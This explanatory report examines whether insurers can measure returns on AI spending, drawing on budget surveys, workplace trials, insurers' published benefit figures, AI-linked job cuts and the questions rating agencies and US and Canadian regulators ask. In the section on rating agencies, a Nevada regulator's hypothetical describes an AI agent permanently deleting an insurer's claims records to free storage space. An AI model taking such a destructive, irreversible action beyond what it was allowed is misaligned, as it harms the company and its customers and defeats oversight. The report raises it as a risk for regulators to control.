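For the invented insurer with $1 billion of premium, treating premium as its only revenue, that would be an increase from $6 million to $19 million. A combined ratio of 97 would give it an underwriting profit of $30 million. If the extra $13 million brought no benefit and replaced no other spending, it would raise the ratio by 1.3 points and cut the profit to $17 million. AI spending could easily go unnoticed in the accounts at 0.6% of revenue, but at 1.9% a finance director would normally want to know how it was spent.

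In July 2025, Morningstar DBRS, another rating agency, described a slower increase. According to Canada's Insurance Institute, DBRS put AI's share of North American insurers' technology budgets at 8% in 2024 and expected it to rise to more than 20% over the next three to five years. DBRS estimated from examples that insurers had made public that AI takes roughly three years or more to pay for itself, longer than Gallagher's respondents expected.

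The two spending estimates are hard to reconcile. If an insurer spends 5% of its revenue on technology, DBRS's shares come to 0.4% of revenue in 2024 and about 1% a few years later. BCG's 1.9% of revenue would be 38% of that technology budget in 2026. Spending may have accelerated after DBRS wrote its report, or BCG's respondents may have counted data clean-up and staff time that an insurer would not put in a technology budget. BCG's figure is also an expected one, and could turn out too high if projects start late.

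More recent reports show the same trend. In a KPMG survey of insurance executives, 90% said their company's AI budget had increased. On 20 November, Sanjose (2026) reported in *Insurance AI spend soars as measurable returns stay out of reach* that heavy investment had not yet improved the performance of insurers as a whole.

More than four in five insurers spend at least $5 million a year on AI, and 14% spend more than $50 million, according to an April report by Simplifai that CIO Dive summarised. Simplifai says finance teams cannot connect this spending to returns, which keeps projects in the pilot phase. The company sells AI agents and drew on other firms' data. The figures probably describe larger insurers, since $5 million would be a large sum for a small mutual insurer.

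### The case for spending first

An insurer can have good reasons to spend on AI before it can prove a return. Measuring the return also costs money, and is worthwhile only if the result might change a decision. The audit of claims handlers' errors in the previous section would cost about $400,000. It would not make sense for a tool that costs $50,000 a year, because even if the tool were useless, the insurer would have to run it for eight years to lose as much as the audit costs.

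Insurers may also learn things from early projects that the projects' ROI does not measure. A failed attempt to summarise medical records might reveal that a third of the records are unreadable scans, and fixing them would help the next project. If Hopper is right that the cost benefits will take years to appear, an insurer that insisted on proof within 12 months would cancel some projects that would have paid off. It would also have less experience than its competitors when the technology improved.

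Fear of falling behind is also partly rational. DBRS concluded that insurers need to invest in AI to stay competitive, and BCG warns that the "window to establish AI leadership" is narrowing. Suppose competitors use AI to cut their expenses by 2 points of premium and lower their prices to match. The invented insurer does the same and keeps its underwriting profit at about 3% of premium. Comparing the year before with the year after would show no return, but without AI the insurer would have had to accept a profit of about 1% or lose customers. The return is real but very hard to see, because the right baseline is the lower profit the insurer would have made without AI.

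But insurers can use this argument to excuse almost any result. An insurer whose profit did not change can say that it would otherwise have fallen, and nobody can easily check. BCG also has an interest in urging insurers to act quickly, and its own 2025 study does not show that most insurers already benefit from AI. Only 38% of the 56 property and casualty insurers in the sample, or about 21 companies, reported value from AI at scale, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

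In AM Best's survey, only 20% of insurers called themselves first movers, while 53% said they were cautiously keeping pace with the industry and 27% wanted to be "successful followers" that learn from others. Following can sensibly save money on experiments if the leaders know what works. But if the leaders haven't measured their returns either, followers can copy only their spending, and budgets can rise across the industry without anyone knowing whether the spending is worthwhile.

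### What an insurer loses by not knowing

Capgemini argues that without measurement an insurer can't confirm what works or stop what doesn't. Suppose an insurer has ten AI tools that cost $0.5 million a year each. Six bring in $0.9 million each and four bring in $0.1 million each. Together they cost $5.0 million and bring in $5.8 million, an ROI of 16%, which may satisfy the board. If the insurer measured each tool's return and canceled those four, it would spend $3.0 million and bring in $5.4 million, an ROI of 80%. Its net gain would rise from $0.8 million to $2.4 million a year.

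Without tracking, tools are also harder to improve. One of the four weak tools might only need better scans or another hour of training, but an insurer that never recorded how the old version performed can't compare a new one with it. Meanwhile, cancelling the tool becomes more expensive each year as staff get used to it and other systems come to depend on it.

The argument that AI spending is justified by what insurers learn from it also depends on keeping records. In Capgemini's survey, 69% of the top group systematically tracked their AI experiments and what they learned from them, compared with 24% of other insurers. The comparison is partly circular because of how Capgemini chose the top group. But if about three-quarters of other insurers don't systematically track what their experiments teach them, learning is a weak justification for much of their spending.

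An insurer that doesn't track its savings can also commit too much money to AI. For *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why*, the consultancy Bain surveyed 951 companies with revenue above $100 million in nine sectors, including financial services. It found that 37% of companies had aimed to cut costs by 11% to 20% through automation, but nearly 40% of those that measured the outcome had saved 10% or less. Even so, 90% were raising their budgets again, this time for AI agents. Carrier Management reported in June that Bain called it "a circular bet with a structural leak" to pay for new AI out of the savings expected from earlier projects.

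The invented insurer could easily make this mistake. It could budget for $3 million of savings from its summarising tool and commit that sum to a new set of agents. If it then turns only $1.2 million of the saved time into cash, it has to find another $1.8 million. If it assumes that savings from the agents will cover the gap, the problem grows with each round of spending.

Spending without strict tracking is therefore much easier to defend for a $50,000 trial than for a system that 400 claims handlers use every day. Even in a trial, the insurer can easily record a baseline and make someone responsible for the result. It can save the randomised comparison for tools it wants to expand.

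Insurers may soon have less money for AI whose returns they don't track. Lisay (2026), in *Soft market will punish carriers whose AI strategy stopped at cost-cutting*, reported in November that the consultancy West Monroe and SAS both expect insurers to have to show returns on AI in 2027, as falling insurance prices squeeze their margins. Both firms sell to insurers, but the arithmetic supports their forecast. If prices fall by 3% while claims and expenses stay the same, a combined ratio of 97 rises to 100, which eliminates the underwriting profit. An AI budget of 1.9% of revenue then becomes an obvious place to look for savings, and a manager with no figures on a tool's returns may lose it even if it is useful.

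## What gains have been reported, and how strong is the evidence?

Stronger evidence on AI in insurance tends to show smaller gains. Randomised trials and staged rollouts have mostly found improvements of zero to about 15%, usually in customer service. Insurers and brokers have announced much larger benefits, but outsiders can rarely check the calculations.

No published randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested generative AI in claims or underwriting at a private insurer. The comparison at If P&C Insurance comes closest, but it counted the items a model found without measuring their monetary value.

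### Trials in insurance work

The trial most like claims handling took place in American unemployment insurance, a state-run programme that pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. If a worker and an employer disagree about why the job ended, an adjudicator sends them questions. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. Eight adjudicators in Colorado worked on 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it.

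The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. Judging by the trial's statistics, the true saving could be as much as about 40 seconds, but not several minutes. Reviewers who did not know how each questionnaire had been written saw no clear difference in quality. Adjudicators said the tool helped them finish easy cases quickly, but in harder cases they spent the time they had saved correcting its drafts.

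A comparison with old records would have made the tool look much better. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those the state had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals. But they also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators had no backlog to clear and knew that someone would judge their work, so they probably took more care. They may also have been more skilled than average. An insurer that compared a new tool's output with last year's files could easily credit the tool with improvements that came from differences like these.

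The result may not hold for newer tools. Claimants' data had to stay in the state's own computing environment, so the team used a small version of Meta's Llama 3, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The tool may also have helped two adjudicators whose questions were worse than their colleagues' without it. Both said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questions these two wrote with it.

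In a much larger experiment in 2021, a Chinese insurance agency randomly gave some of its roughly 11,000 agents an AI prediction of how likely each customer was to buy. The model based its predictions on customers' responses to advertisements. The other agents could also see these responses but had to interpret them themselves. Liu (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services*, found that the prediction raised agents' premium sales by 14% and their commission by 16%.

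It also increased adverse selection, the tendency of riskier customers to buy more insurance. Liu attributes this to agents concentrating on likely buyers and putting less effort into finding out how risky they were. The agency earns commission on every sale, while the insurer pays the claims. If a similar tool raised the premium of the invented insurer from the earlier examples by 14%, and expenses grew in proportion, a rise in claims from 65% to 65.4% of premium would cut the insurer's margin from 3% to 2.6% and eliminate the extra profit. A broker and an insurer could measure the same tool correctly and reach opposite conclusions about its return.

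Two smaller pieces of evidence also come from insurance sales. *Managing Intelligence*, an earlier study of agents who help people choose health insurance, links AI recommendations to 21% shorter enrolment calls. Customers also switched plans less often afterward, which suggests the advice improved. *Introducing Axlerod* (2026) describes a chatbot that looks up policy details for independent agents. In a test with only two people, the chatbot cut the average search from 7.55 seconds to 5.13. Even if the result is right, an agent who made 100 searches a day would save only about four minutes.

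### Trials in customer service

Researchers have better evidence from customer service, where companies record the length of every call and can easily give a tool to some staff before others. The reference study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed the staggered introduction of an AI assistant for support staff. Ni and colleagues' trial at Alibaba, described earlier, tested a similar assistant. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Alibaba trial, in which an AI agent dealt with customers itself while staff supervised. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied the closest setting to an insurer, a large European asset manager's call centre, where AI analysed recorded calls so that trainers could give better feedback.

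| Study | Staff | Comparison | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | Staggered introduction | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Better among less experienced staff, slightly worse among the most experienced |
| Ni and colleagues | 5,940 chat agents | Random | Chats 1.1% shorter | Higher ratings, no clear change in repeat contacts |
| Wang and colleagues | 647 chat workers | Random | Shorter chats | Much lower ratings on chats suitable for the AI, little change in repeat contacts |
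| Fouarge and colleagues | About 150 call-centre agents | Staggered introduction | Calls 9% to 10% shorter | Slightly higher customer satisfaction |

Insurers can probably expect some of these time savings on routine calls, such as questions about a bill or the progress of a claim. New staff are likely to benefit most, since calls at the asset manager became 17% shorter for agents with little experience and 7% for those with more. But only two of the five teams received the AI feedback, so another change in those teams could explain part of the difference.

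The asset manager's saving was also modest. Its agents took 187,839 calls in 11 months. If every call had been a minute shorter, the company would have saved about 3,100 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs among 147 agents. Agents did not handle more calls on an average day, because the number of calls depends on customers. They did handle more on busy days, so the company might eventually need fewer people to cover its peaks.

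The second Alibaba trial is a warning for insurers that want AI agents to handle claims. The company gave its agent only standard problems, which made up less than 10% of chats. When the agent couldn't solve a technical problem, a worker could usually take over without harming service. Takeovers were much less successful when the customer was already angry, and workers put less effort into those chats. Pay may have contributed, since workers seem to have earned a quality bonus only on chats unsuitable for the AI. People whose homes have just flooded are likely to be more upset than online shoppers, so an insurer would probably want staff to take over earlier.

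In the same trial, with the agent handling some of the routine work, staff gave more attention to the remaining chats. Across all chats, service became faster without a material change in quality. An insurer might therefore underestimate the return if it evaluated only the claims its agent handled, or overlook the unhappy customers if it looked only at the overall average.

### Insurers that use more analytics

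WTW surveyed 59 property and casualty insurers in the United States and Canada for its 2026 Advanced Analytics and AI Survey. Insurance Journal reported that insurers with more sophisticated analytics had combined ratios six percentage points lower than slower adopters between 2022 and 2024, and premium growth three points higher. WTW calls the two groups "leaders" and "learners", according to *WTW Survey Highlights Growing AI and Analytics Adoption by Insurers* (2026).

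The six-point difference would be worth $60 million a year to the invented insurer with $1 billion of premium, or about 36 times the annual cost of its summarising tool. But the survey compares companies that chose their own analytics, and these companies also differ in many other ways.

One possible explanation for the gap is size. WTW found that larger insurers and those that concentrate on personal insurance, such as home and car cover, used more advanced analytics. Suppose that analytics had no effect, and that large insurers had an average combined ratio of 95 and small ones 105, because large insurers spread their fixed costs over more policies. If 80% of the leaders and 20% of the learners were large, the leaders would average 97 and the learners 103. The difference in size alone would produce the six-point gap.

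Good management could also explain why insurers with better analytics earned more. An insurer that is strict about which risks it accepts may also be quick to buy better models, and would have earned more even without them. Profitable insurers can also afford more analysts and software. If WTW grouped the companies by the analytics they had when they answered the survey, some of the leaders may have adopted those analytics only after the profitable years.

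Luck also affects insurers' results, particularly through where their customers live. The combined ratio of the whole American property and casualty industry fell from 99.2 in the first quarter of 2025 to 92.4 a year later, according to Verisk. That change is bigger than the gap WTW found, and AI can hardly explain it. The Los Angeles wildfires happened in the first quarter of 2025, and insurers covering few homes in California would have done better that winter regardless of their software. WTW's three-year period evens out some of this luck, but 59 companies is a small sample. With 20 insurers in each group and a typical spread of 10 points between insurers, the margin of error on the gap would be about six points.

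The period is also too early to show much about generative AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, late in the first of the three years. In Celent's surveys, fewer than a third of North American insurers had adopted generative AI by 2024, and a tool introduced late that year could hardly have affected the year's results.

"Analytics" in this survey largely means pricing models. Close to 80% of the insurers relied on advanced rating and pricing models, including every insurer of personal cars. Advanced analytics were used by 33% to detect fraud and by 25% to sort claims by complexity, while 16% used AI to support human underwriters. More than half used generative AI when they answered the survey, but they may not have used it in 2022 to 2024.

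Better pricing could still account for some of the gap. In Hedges' formula, discussed earlier, a small improvement in a model's accuracy lowered claims by 1.1% of premium, so good analytics could plausibly have an effect of a point or two. But part of that benefit comes at competitors' expense, so if all the learners caught up, the leaders would lose some of their advantage and the industry's combined ratio would improve by much less than the gap suggests.

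WTW could follow the same insurers over time to test whether analytics caused the leaders' six-point lead. If the leaders were already that far ahead before they adopted their current models, the models have not added to their lead. If the gap opened soon after each insurer adopted them, the case for analytics would be much stronger. WTW sells consulting and technology to insurers, so it would benefit from that result. Its respondents were senior analytics, actuarial and strategy executives, according to Reinsurance News, and many of them probably helped choose the models.

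### What insurers and brokers have published

Large insurers rarely publish results from their use of AI, according to Evident's reviews of public disclosures. Invezz's *Is insurance AI just a cost-cutter?* reports that 12 of the 30 insurers in Evident's 2025 review had disclosed at least one use of AI with a tangible business outcome, and three had given a sum of money. The three were Zurich, the British insurer Aviva and the Canadian property and casualty insurer Intact.

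Evident (2026) found that 20 of the 30 had reported an outcome by June 2026, but that five companies accounted for 48% of the well-documented uses. The increase in reporting could mean that more projects succeeded, or that investors had begun to ask about them.

The published outcomes are a small and probably flattering selection. The 30 insurers together have published outcomes for 65 uses of AI, while Allianz alone has registered more than 900 uses, according to Insurance Business. Companies have more reason to publicise a success than a cancelled tool. Insurers reported higher productivity for 75% of the 65 and more revenue for 2%, or about one case. In 2025, Evident found no AI that generated revenue.

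Three insurers have published a total for the whole company.

| Insurer | Reported benefit | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Manulife (Canada) | CA$300 million of "AI enterprise value" in fiscal 2025 | CA$1 billion by 2027 |
| Intact (Canada) | CA$200 million a year from its AI models | More than CA$500 million a year by 2030 |
| Generali (Italy) | €100 million of "run-rate" effect on profit in fiscal 2025 | More than €350 million by 2027 |

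These three figures measure different things. Manulife's "enterprise value" could combine lower costs, extra sales and an estimate for time saved, and the total would depend heavily on how the company values an hour saved. Intact counts the benefits of its models, which presumably include pricing models that it would have built whether or not they were called AI. Generali's figure is closer to profit, but a run-rate is a yearly pace, not necessarily money the company has received. Tools that began saving €8.3 million a month in December would end the year with a run-rate of about €100 million, but would have saved only €8.3 million.

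None of the figures is a return on investment, because they come without the matching cost of AI. Intact reported a benefit of $150 million and an investment of $500 million in 2024, but dividing one by the other would not give its return on AI. The $500 million covered all of its technology, including systems unrelated to AI, and the benefit may recur every year, unlike much of the investment. The true return could therefore be well above or well below zero.

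Manulife and Generali would have to increase their benefits by more than 80% a year to reach their targets, while Intact would need roughly 20% a year. Intact's target may be more cautious. Intact has also published figures for at least two years, so investors can compare its next figure with earlier ones.

HUB International, a large American broker, has given its 20,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude. It reported an 85% rise in productivity and 2.5 hours saved per employee a week, according to Closemode Weekly Signal's *Why Your AI Isn't Working for You*. The two figures cannot both describe the whole job, because an 85% rise in productivity would save more than 18 hours in a 40-hour week. They are consistent if the 85% applies only to tasks that used to take about five and a half hours a week. Over the whole job, saving 2.5 hours is a productivity gain of between 6% and 7%, much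 closer to the gains in the customer service trials.

By the end of 2025, Lemonade's chatbot handled 96% of first reports of claims, and automation handled about 55% of all claims, according to company figures reported by TechSpot. These figures indicate how much an insurer can automate, but they don't measure financial returns. A company could automate 55% of its claims and still lose money if the software overpaid them, or if they were mostly small claims that staff had previously settled in a few minutes.

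### What executives and adjusters think

Most executives believe that AI helps, according to the answers on productivity in AM Best's survey. The Colorado trial shows that such impressions may be a poor guide to time saved. All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half thought it saved time in preparing questionnaires, but the average saving was four seconds.

*You Know Who Really Hates AI* (2026) cites research by the employer-review site Glassdoor, which found that 98% of claims adjusters who mentioned AI in their posts criticised it. They typically complained that managers forced error-prone tools on them and on customers, and that adjusters had to deal with the consequences.

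These posts are a poor guide to what the average adjuster thinks, because annoyed employees are more likely to write about a tool than satisfied ones. But executives could easily miss the extra work the posts describe. Suppose AI saves five minutes on each first report of a claim, but one report in ten contains errors that take an adjuster 50 minutes to correct. The department then saves no time, even though the team that takes the reports appears more productive. An insurer can check for this by measuring the time spent on a claim from the first report to the final payment.

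### Job cuts

Some insurers and brokers now cite AI when they cut jobs. Acrisure, a large American broker, announced in May 2026 that it would cut 2,250 jobs, about 11% of its workforce, in phases through 2027. *AI is cutting insurance jobs* (Green, 2026) reports that Acrisure had already cut 400 accounting and back-office jobs in October 2025. The company's chief executive, Greg Williams, told employees that some client work that once took "days or weeks" now took minutes.

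Allianz Partners, which sells travel insurance and assistance, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs in Europe out of more than 22,000. It expects to do this through severance agreements, early retirement and similar measures, according to Kahl (2026), in *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs*. ERGO, a German insurer owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, aims to cut about 1,000 jobs in Germany by 2030, partly because of AI.

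Job cuts are the most direct way to turn saved time into cash, but the announcements do not show that AI has saved the time. If a broker saved the 2.5 hours a week that HUB reports and used all of it to cut jobs, it could eliminate about 6% of them, whereas Acrisure is eliminating 11%. Acrisure has also automated accounting, so its AI may save considerably more time, or the company may have other reasons for some of the cuts. Jerry Theodorou of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, told Green that savings in underwriting raise insurers' margins and, at listed companies, the share price. A company that wants to cut costs anyway may therefore find it convenient to attribute job cuts to AI.

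Kahl's report doesn't estimate what Allianz Partners will save, and an outsider would find it hard to do so. Suppose that 1,800 jobs cost €60,000 each a year and the AI that replaces them costs €30 million a year. Leaving out severance, the company would save €108 million a year in wages, for an ROI of 260%. If it would have cut 600 of those jobs anyway, the wage savings from AI fall to €72 million and the ROI falls to 140%. Investors can see the number of employees and, in time, the company's total expenses, but not how many people it would have employed without AI.

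Research by the consultancy Gartner also suggests that job cuts are a poor sign of a good return. About 80% of organisations that had piloted or deployed autonomous technology had reduced their workforce, and the rate was almost the same for those with strong returns as for those with modest or negative ones (Snape, 2026, *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*). The research was not specific to insurance. The rate also does not show how many jobs each organisation cut, or where, so those with strong returns might have cut more jobs or chosen better places to cut them.

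Official employment figures are also inconclusive. American finance and insurance companies employed about 82,000 (1.2%) fewer people in August 2026 than a year earlier. Insurers and related businesses lost 6,300 jobs in August alone, according to *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story* (Sellers, 2026). Robert Hartwig, an economist at the University of South Carolina, told Marketplace that the current anxiety resembles predictions in 1999 that online sales would make insurance agents obsolete. He expects routine jobs to keep shrinking but demand to continue for people who can make difficult judgements.

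Employment of claims adjusters fell much more steeply, by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026, according to official data reported by TechSpot. In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected a fall of only 5% over a decade. AI is a plausible cause, because insurers have reduced entry-level hiring in claims while keeping senior adjusters for complicated cases. But fewer disasters would also reduce the need for adjusters, and Verisk reports that the cost of claims fell 9.6% in the first quarter of 2026. The employment figures don't show whether AI or fewer disasters caused the drop.

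Insurers are also adding expensive staff. At the 30 companies Evident follows, total employment fell 2.2% in a year while AI specialist jobs rose 32%, to almost 2% of the workforce. That is roughly 45 more AI specialists and 265 fewer people in other jobs for every 10,000 employees a year earlier. Counting only the 265 would overstate the savings, because specialists usually cost more than the clerical staff whose work they automate.

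Other insurers save time without cutting jobs. An Economist Impact report sponsored by SAS found that they often use the time to build new tools or handle more claims, so productivity gains don't always lead to immediate cost savings. Indiana Farmers Insurance, a mutual with 250 employees, decided against AI-related layoffs and is making AI skills a requirement for all staff, according to Carrier Management. If those employees could eventually handle 10% more policies, the company would avoid hiring 25 people, but the saving would appear in its accounts only as growth without new staff.

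## Who outside the company asks for proof that the AI works?

Rating agencies and insurance regulators both ask insurers about AI, but neither normally asks whether a system has earned back its cost. Rating agencies want to know how AI affects an insurer's ability to pay its claims and debts. Regulators also want to know whether AI could harm customers.

### What Moody's expects from AI

Moody's expects AI's benefits for insurers to be material but gradual, and its analyst describes the likely effect on credit as neutral to positive. In the August report that Mixides summarised, the agency cautioned that insurers have to pay upfront for technology, data, computing capacity, governance and specialist staff, and that many will have to run AI alongside their old systems before they see the full savings. It added that they may have to pass some of those savings on to customers, particularly where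 policies are similar and switching is easy, as in car insurance.

Moody's considers retail property and casualty distribution, the selling of standard policies such as home and car cover, the business most vulnerable to disruption in the near term. It involves many transactions, routine processes and nearly interchangeable services (Musselwhite, 2026, *Retail P&C most vulnerable to AI disruption within insurance sector*). Moody's expects AI to affect life insurers less because they have more complex products, obligations that last for decades and stricter rules of conduct.

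Musselwhite also reports Moody's conclusion that AI creates new vulnerabilities faster than it reduces existing ones. That is still compatible with a neutral-to-positive effect on credit if the savings arrive every year while the new vulnerabilities, such as dependence on one AI supplier, only rarely lead to a large loss. But in that case, a rating agency could learn little from a few good years about how safe an insurer's AI is.

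Among brokers, too, Moody's expects those with scale and good data to benefit most from technology, though many are reinvesting their gains in technology and staff, so profits may not rise immediately (Mixides, 2026, *AI and tech investment to drive next phase of growth*). Moody's does not consider AI a significant threat to large brokers, because advice to businesses with complex needs is difficult to automate.

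Debt makes even a small gain or loss important to some brokers. Moody's expects brokers with speculative-grade (riskier) credit ratings to owe 6.5 to 7.5 times their EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Suppose such a broker has revenue of $300 million, EBITDA of $90 million and debt of $630 million, a ratio of 7. If AI raised its profit margin from 30% to 32%, EBITDA would rise to $96 million and the ratio would fall to about 6.6. But if an AI error left a client without flood cover and the broker had to pay $10 million that its own insurance did not cover, it would lose more than a year and a half of the extra $6 million a year.

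### How AI could change an insurer's rating

The invented insurer with $1 billion of premium makes an underwriting profit of $30 million a year. If AI cut its expenses by 2% of premium, its profit would rise to $50 million, which a rating agency would notice. If competitors saved as much and the insurer had to pass three-quarters of its savings on to customers, it would keep only $5 million of the extra $20 million. More accurate pricing could also raise profits, but an insurer whose competitors improve their pricing first may lose its most profitable customers.

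AI could also damage a rating through an operational failure. Suppose a supplier's update makes the insurer's pricing model undercharge a tenth of its customers by 20% for a year. Those customers pay $100 million instead of $125 million, and the $25 million shortfall removes most of the year's underwriting profit. The summarising tool in the earlier example would take 30 years to make up for the error, even in its most favourable cash case, where it produced a net benefit of $0.83 million a year.

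A rating agency therefore has good reason to care more about controls than about the ROI of a single tool. This argument is much weaker for an insurer's whole AI budget. If the invented insurer spent as much on AI as BCG's respondents expected to, the budget would take almost two-thirds of its underwriting profit. Whether that money produces a return could affect the insurer's financial strength within a few years.

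According to its *Insurance Companies Increasingly Look to AI* (2025), Morningstar DBRS considers AI's risks mainly through two parts of its credit analysis, an insurer's franchise (roughly, the strength of its market position) and its risk profile. Losing customers to a competitor with better pricing would weaken the franchise, while a faulty update would affect the risk profile.

For now, AI seems unlikely to cause many downgrades of insurers. Beinsure's *AI Could Trigger Rating Downgrades in High-Risk Sectors, Insurance Insulated* (2026) describes a test in which AI had limited or no effect on ratings in 86% of sub-sectors, with insurance among the safer ones.

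### Why rating agencies ask about governance

AI governance means the policies, tests, records and responsibilities a company uses to control its AI systems. S&P Global Ratings expects it to distinguish the insurers that succeed from those that fall behind, according to *AI governance will separate winning insurers from laggards* (Recamara, 2026). Moody's puts more weight on data, money and the ability to redesign processes. The two may differ mostly in emphasis, since an insurer that can't say which data its models use probably has poor governance as well as poor data.

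S&P Global Ratings has also surveyed reinsurers about AI, and its *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026* (2026) concludes that they are adopting it successfully, mainly in support functions, process automation and risk management. Successful adoption doesn't necessarily mean a positive return, and S&P's summary gives no figure for returns. But how reinsurers use AI is relevant to their creditworthiness, because an error in an internal report is usually easier to correct than one in a large reinsurance contract.

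DBRS seems to have become more concerned about AI governance. In July 2025 it called the risks and challenges of AI an important part of its credit risk analysis. By December 2026 it treated AI governance as the central credit issue for insurers and reinsurers, according to *AI laggards face higher costs, slower claims* (Bolivar, 2026). The headline describes the opposite danger, that an insurer may adopt AI too slowly.

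AM Best has explained in more detail what evidence it might want. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best spoke to a working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate their rules. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), he said that AI does not create a separate category of risk, so bad pricing is still an underwriting risk and a claims-handling error is still an operational risk. The presentation did not change AM Best's rating criteria.

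Imsirovic would look for a list of AI systems and the decisions they affect, the tests and approvals before launch, and an example of a person overruling the AI. Monitoring is weak evidence of control if it never leads to changes, such as limiting a model's use or adding human review when the model becomes less accurate.

AM Best often has to rely on less than this. Most insurers told Imsirovic, usually in conversation, that a human was "in the loop", but few produced much documentation. AM Best has no official process for gathering data on AI governance, although Imsirovic said that might change. Most companies were keen to describe how AI would improve their processes. A rating agency may therefore hear a lot about expected benefits but see little evidence of controls or results.

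Imsirovic said that insurers that adopted AI early tend to have higher ratings and more developed risk management, and that newcomers were a greater concern. This is consistent with good management explaining some of the gap WTW found.

AI agents need stronger controls because they can act as well as advise. Gennady Stolyarov, a regulator from Nevada, compared a chatbot that gives a customer false information with an agent that permanently deletes an insurer's claims records to free storage space. Staff can correct the false information, but the company might never recover from losing its records. Imsirovic replied that how much insurers consider such failures depends partly on how sophisticated their AI use is. Insurers' agents were still mostly in early pilots, often for tasks such as answering common questions.

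### What American state regulators ask

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which each state can issue as guidance. The bulletin says that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law. It also says that regulators expect each insurer to have a written programme for using AI responsibly, covering governance, risk management, internal controls and oversight of outside suppliers. The programme should reduce the risk of "adverse consumer outcomes", which are AI decisions that harm a customer and violate the standards regulators enforce. Refusing a valid claim could count as one, but refusing a claim that the policy excludes normally would not.

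*NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin by early 2026. Insurers in the other states still have to obey the insurance laws the bulletin relies on.

The NAIC has since developed a set of questionnaires for examiners to check how insurers use AI. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began trying them in March 2026. The NAIC renamed the document from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that it is not a certification programme, a rating system or a new law. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), regulators have used it in financial examinations, more general inquiries and market conduct examinations, which concern how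 insurers treat customers.

The draft that the NAIC circulated at the end of August has four parts.

- In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems in each area, such as marketing, underwriting and claims. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact.
- In Exhibit B, it describes its AI programme, including the board's role, staff training, complaints and the oversight of suppliers.
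- In Exhibit C, it gives details of high-risk models, such as their version, purpose, limitations, testing and monitoring.
- In Exhibit D, it lists the data behind its models, from driving behaviour and income to aerial images.

Examiners can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk tasks. They can also accept the insurer's existing list of AI systems instead of a completed form.

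The August draft separates generative AI and agents from other models and gives generalised linear models (GLMs) their own columns. GLMs are a statistical method that insurers commonly use for pricing calculations like the factory's in the earlier example. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC had broadened the pilot, and the draft now describes GLMs as a form of machine learning.

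Separate columns would distinguish old pricing models from new document readers, which would resolve one of the main ambiguities in surveys such as Moody's. But the answers are confidential, so investors and researchers cannot use them to check the surveys.

The working group planned two rounds of public comment in the autumn and a vote on adopting the supplement at the NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026), held in Dallas in November. Even after adoption, examiners would not have to use the supplement, and the draft states that its questions create no new requirements for insurers' AI programmes.

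Some states want to go further. In December, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and would require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). In November, California's insurance department asked insurers for information about their use of AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026).

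California has also finalised a rule that requires insurers to assess how AI, climate risks and cyber threats could affect their finances over the long term, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). This comes closer to covering returns, because an insurer could hardly assess AI's effect on its finances without considering costs and benefits. But the rule is about solvency, the ability to meet obligations, and only a very large wasteful AI project could threaten it.

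### Canada's guideline on models

Canada's federal regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, treats AI as part of model risk. Its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025 and due to take effect in May 2027, applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. It covers AI and machine learning along with older statistical models, so a Canadian insurer will not have to decide whether its pricing model counts as AI.

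Under the guideline, a company should keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each, and apply stricter controls to riskier ones. The controls cover a model's whole life, from design and independent review to monitoring and retirement. Model risk includes financial losses from a flawed or misused model, such as a pricing model that undercharges customers. But an accurate model that costs more than it saves could still satisfy the guideline.

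### A well-controlled system can still lose money

American and Canadian regulators are asking whether AI systems are accurate, fair and under control. No exhibit in the NAIC's draft includes a question about what a system cost or saved.

One question in the draft comes close to covering returns. If an AI system directly affects consumers, the insurer should say whether it reduced staff when it introduced the system. Regulators presumably want to know whether enough people remain to find and correct errors, but an investor might read the same answer as evidence of savings. Insurers also explain how they decide whether a system suits its intended use and should stay in use. They could consider its return when deciding, but the draft does not require it.

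An insurer needs evidence that an AI tool is accurate and fair, and separate evidence that it earns a return. The hypothetical insurer's summarising tool could pass every test of accuracy and fairness and still lose money. A tool that led an insurer to refuse valid claims could show a positive return while breaking the law.

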